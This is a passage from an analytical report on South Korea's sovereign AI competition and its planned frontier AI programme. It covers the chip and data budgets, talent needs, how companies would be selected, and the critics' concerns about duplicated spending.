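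All four models are at least competent, so Korea has met the first of the three goals several times over. Motif also met the second, a strong open-weight model, with fewer than 1,000 chips. For that goal in 2026, a skilled team and free data evidently mattered more than another few thousand chips. The competition provides little evidence about hiring from abroad. Upstage, which took the money, finished second on the index, but nobody has reported whom it hired or what they did.

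A good score does not guarantee that anyone will use the model. Bae wrote in September that many Korean workplaces still relied on Chinese open-weight models, according to the news site iNews24.

### The planned frontier programme

The government has decided that the competition is too small. Its next programme would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in one or more companies in return for shares, and private investors would add at least a similar sum. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the state would spend about 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data.

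The name is more ambitious than the goal, which would be a strong open-weight model rather than a frontier model. *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) reports that Ryu called it unrealistic to aim for parity with the richest American companies and hoped instead to come close to China's best open models.

Ryu also said the state should stop spreading its chips across teams, because 1,000 chips each would not be enough to keep up. He said the companies and experts he had consulted agreed that Korea should concentrate its resources (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The companies' agreement is not surprising, since they stood to gain from a larger programme.

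About 83% of the state's money would go to chips and 17% to data. The ministry's 2027 budget also includes a separate, much smaller programme for generative-AI talent, at 25 billion won or about $19 million (서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). That is little more than one top researcher's reported pay package. The government apparently believes that Korea already has the talent it needs, or that private investors will pay for it.

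The number of chips suits the stated goal. Even if a Vera Rubin chip were no faster than a B200, 10,000 of them would have the peak speed of about 22,500 H100s, slightly more than the fleet DeepSeek's founder described in May 2026. The price is harder to understand, at 385 million won ($285,000) per chip, more than nine times the $30,000 assumed earlier for older chips. It presumably also covers servers, networking and perhaps years of operation.

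A fleet of 22,500 H100 equivalents needs far more researchers than Motif has. It would occupy about 300 researchers and engineers at DeepSeek's ratio of chips to people, and about 180 at Motif's. Korea may well have that many, but they are spread across rivals including LG, SK Telecom, Naver, Upstage and Motif. Bringing them under one leadership could be harder than buying the chips, and the budget doesn't obviously provide for it.

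The $590 million data budget would buy about a trillion tokens of high-quality text at 0.8 won per token, or roughly $59 for a book of 100,000 tokens. Motif used nearly nine trillion tokens from Nvidia for free. More books and broadcasts, like other national data, would probably add little to the model's general ability. The money could instead pay many Korean engineers, doctors and lawyers to write tasks for reinforcement learning, the stage that Motif had to cut short.

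The government has not decided who would get the money. Bae told parliament in October that the ministry had first considered giving the work to the competition's two finalists. It switched to an open call and share purchases because handing more than 10,000 chips to chosen companies would look like favouritism (서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). An opposition lawmaker put the planned private contribution at 11 trillion won and worried that the state would press companies to pay it. The ministry had not decided by then whether to set up a special company for the project.

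The new programme has a tight timetable. The call for applicants was due in December 2026, once parliament had approved the budget, with applicants selected around February and work starting in March 2027. The old competition continues alongside it, and the ministry will also choose that competition's two finalists in February. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, quotes academics who fear that the two programmes will duplicate spending on data and that nobody will use the finalists' models if the new programme produces a better one.

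Concentrating chips is reasonable if the state can identify the right team, but the competition suggests it may not be able to. In 2025 the ministry's reviewers left Motif out of the first five teams, and a year later they eliminated it. If Korea had put all its resources behind one team at the start, it would almost certainly have chosen a different one. A contest costing a few hundred million dollars was a cheap way to discover a team that nobody had expected to win, but the ministry gains little from the discovery if it then chooses partners mainly by size and reputation.

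The ministry plans to use the third-round results when it selects companies for the new programme, and Motif is not taking part in that round. Motif can still apply, but its chief executive has said he will first judge whether the programme would help the company. As of October, the ministry had not decided whether to allow foreign investment, so Nvidia's stake could complicate an application from Motif, which trained Korea's highest-scoring model.
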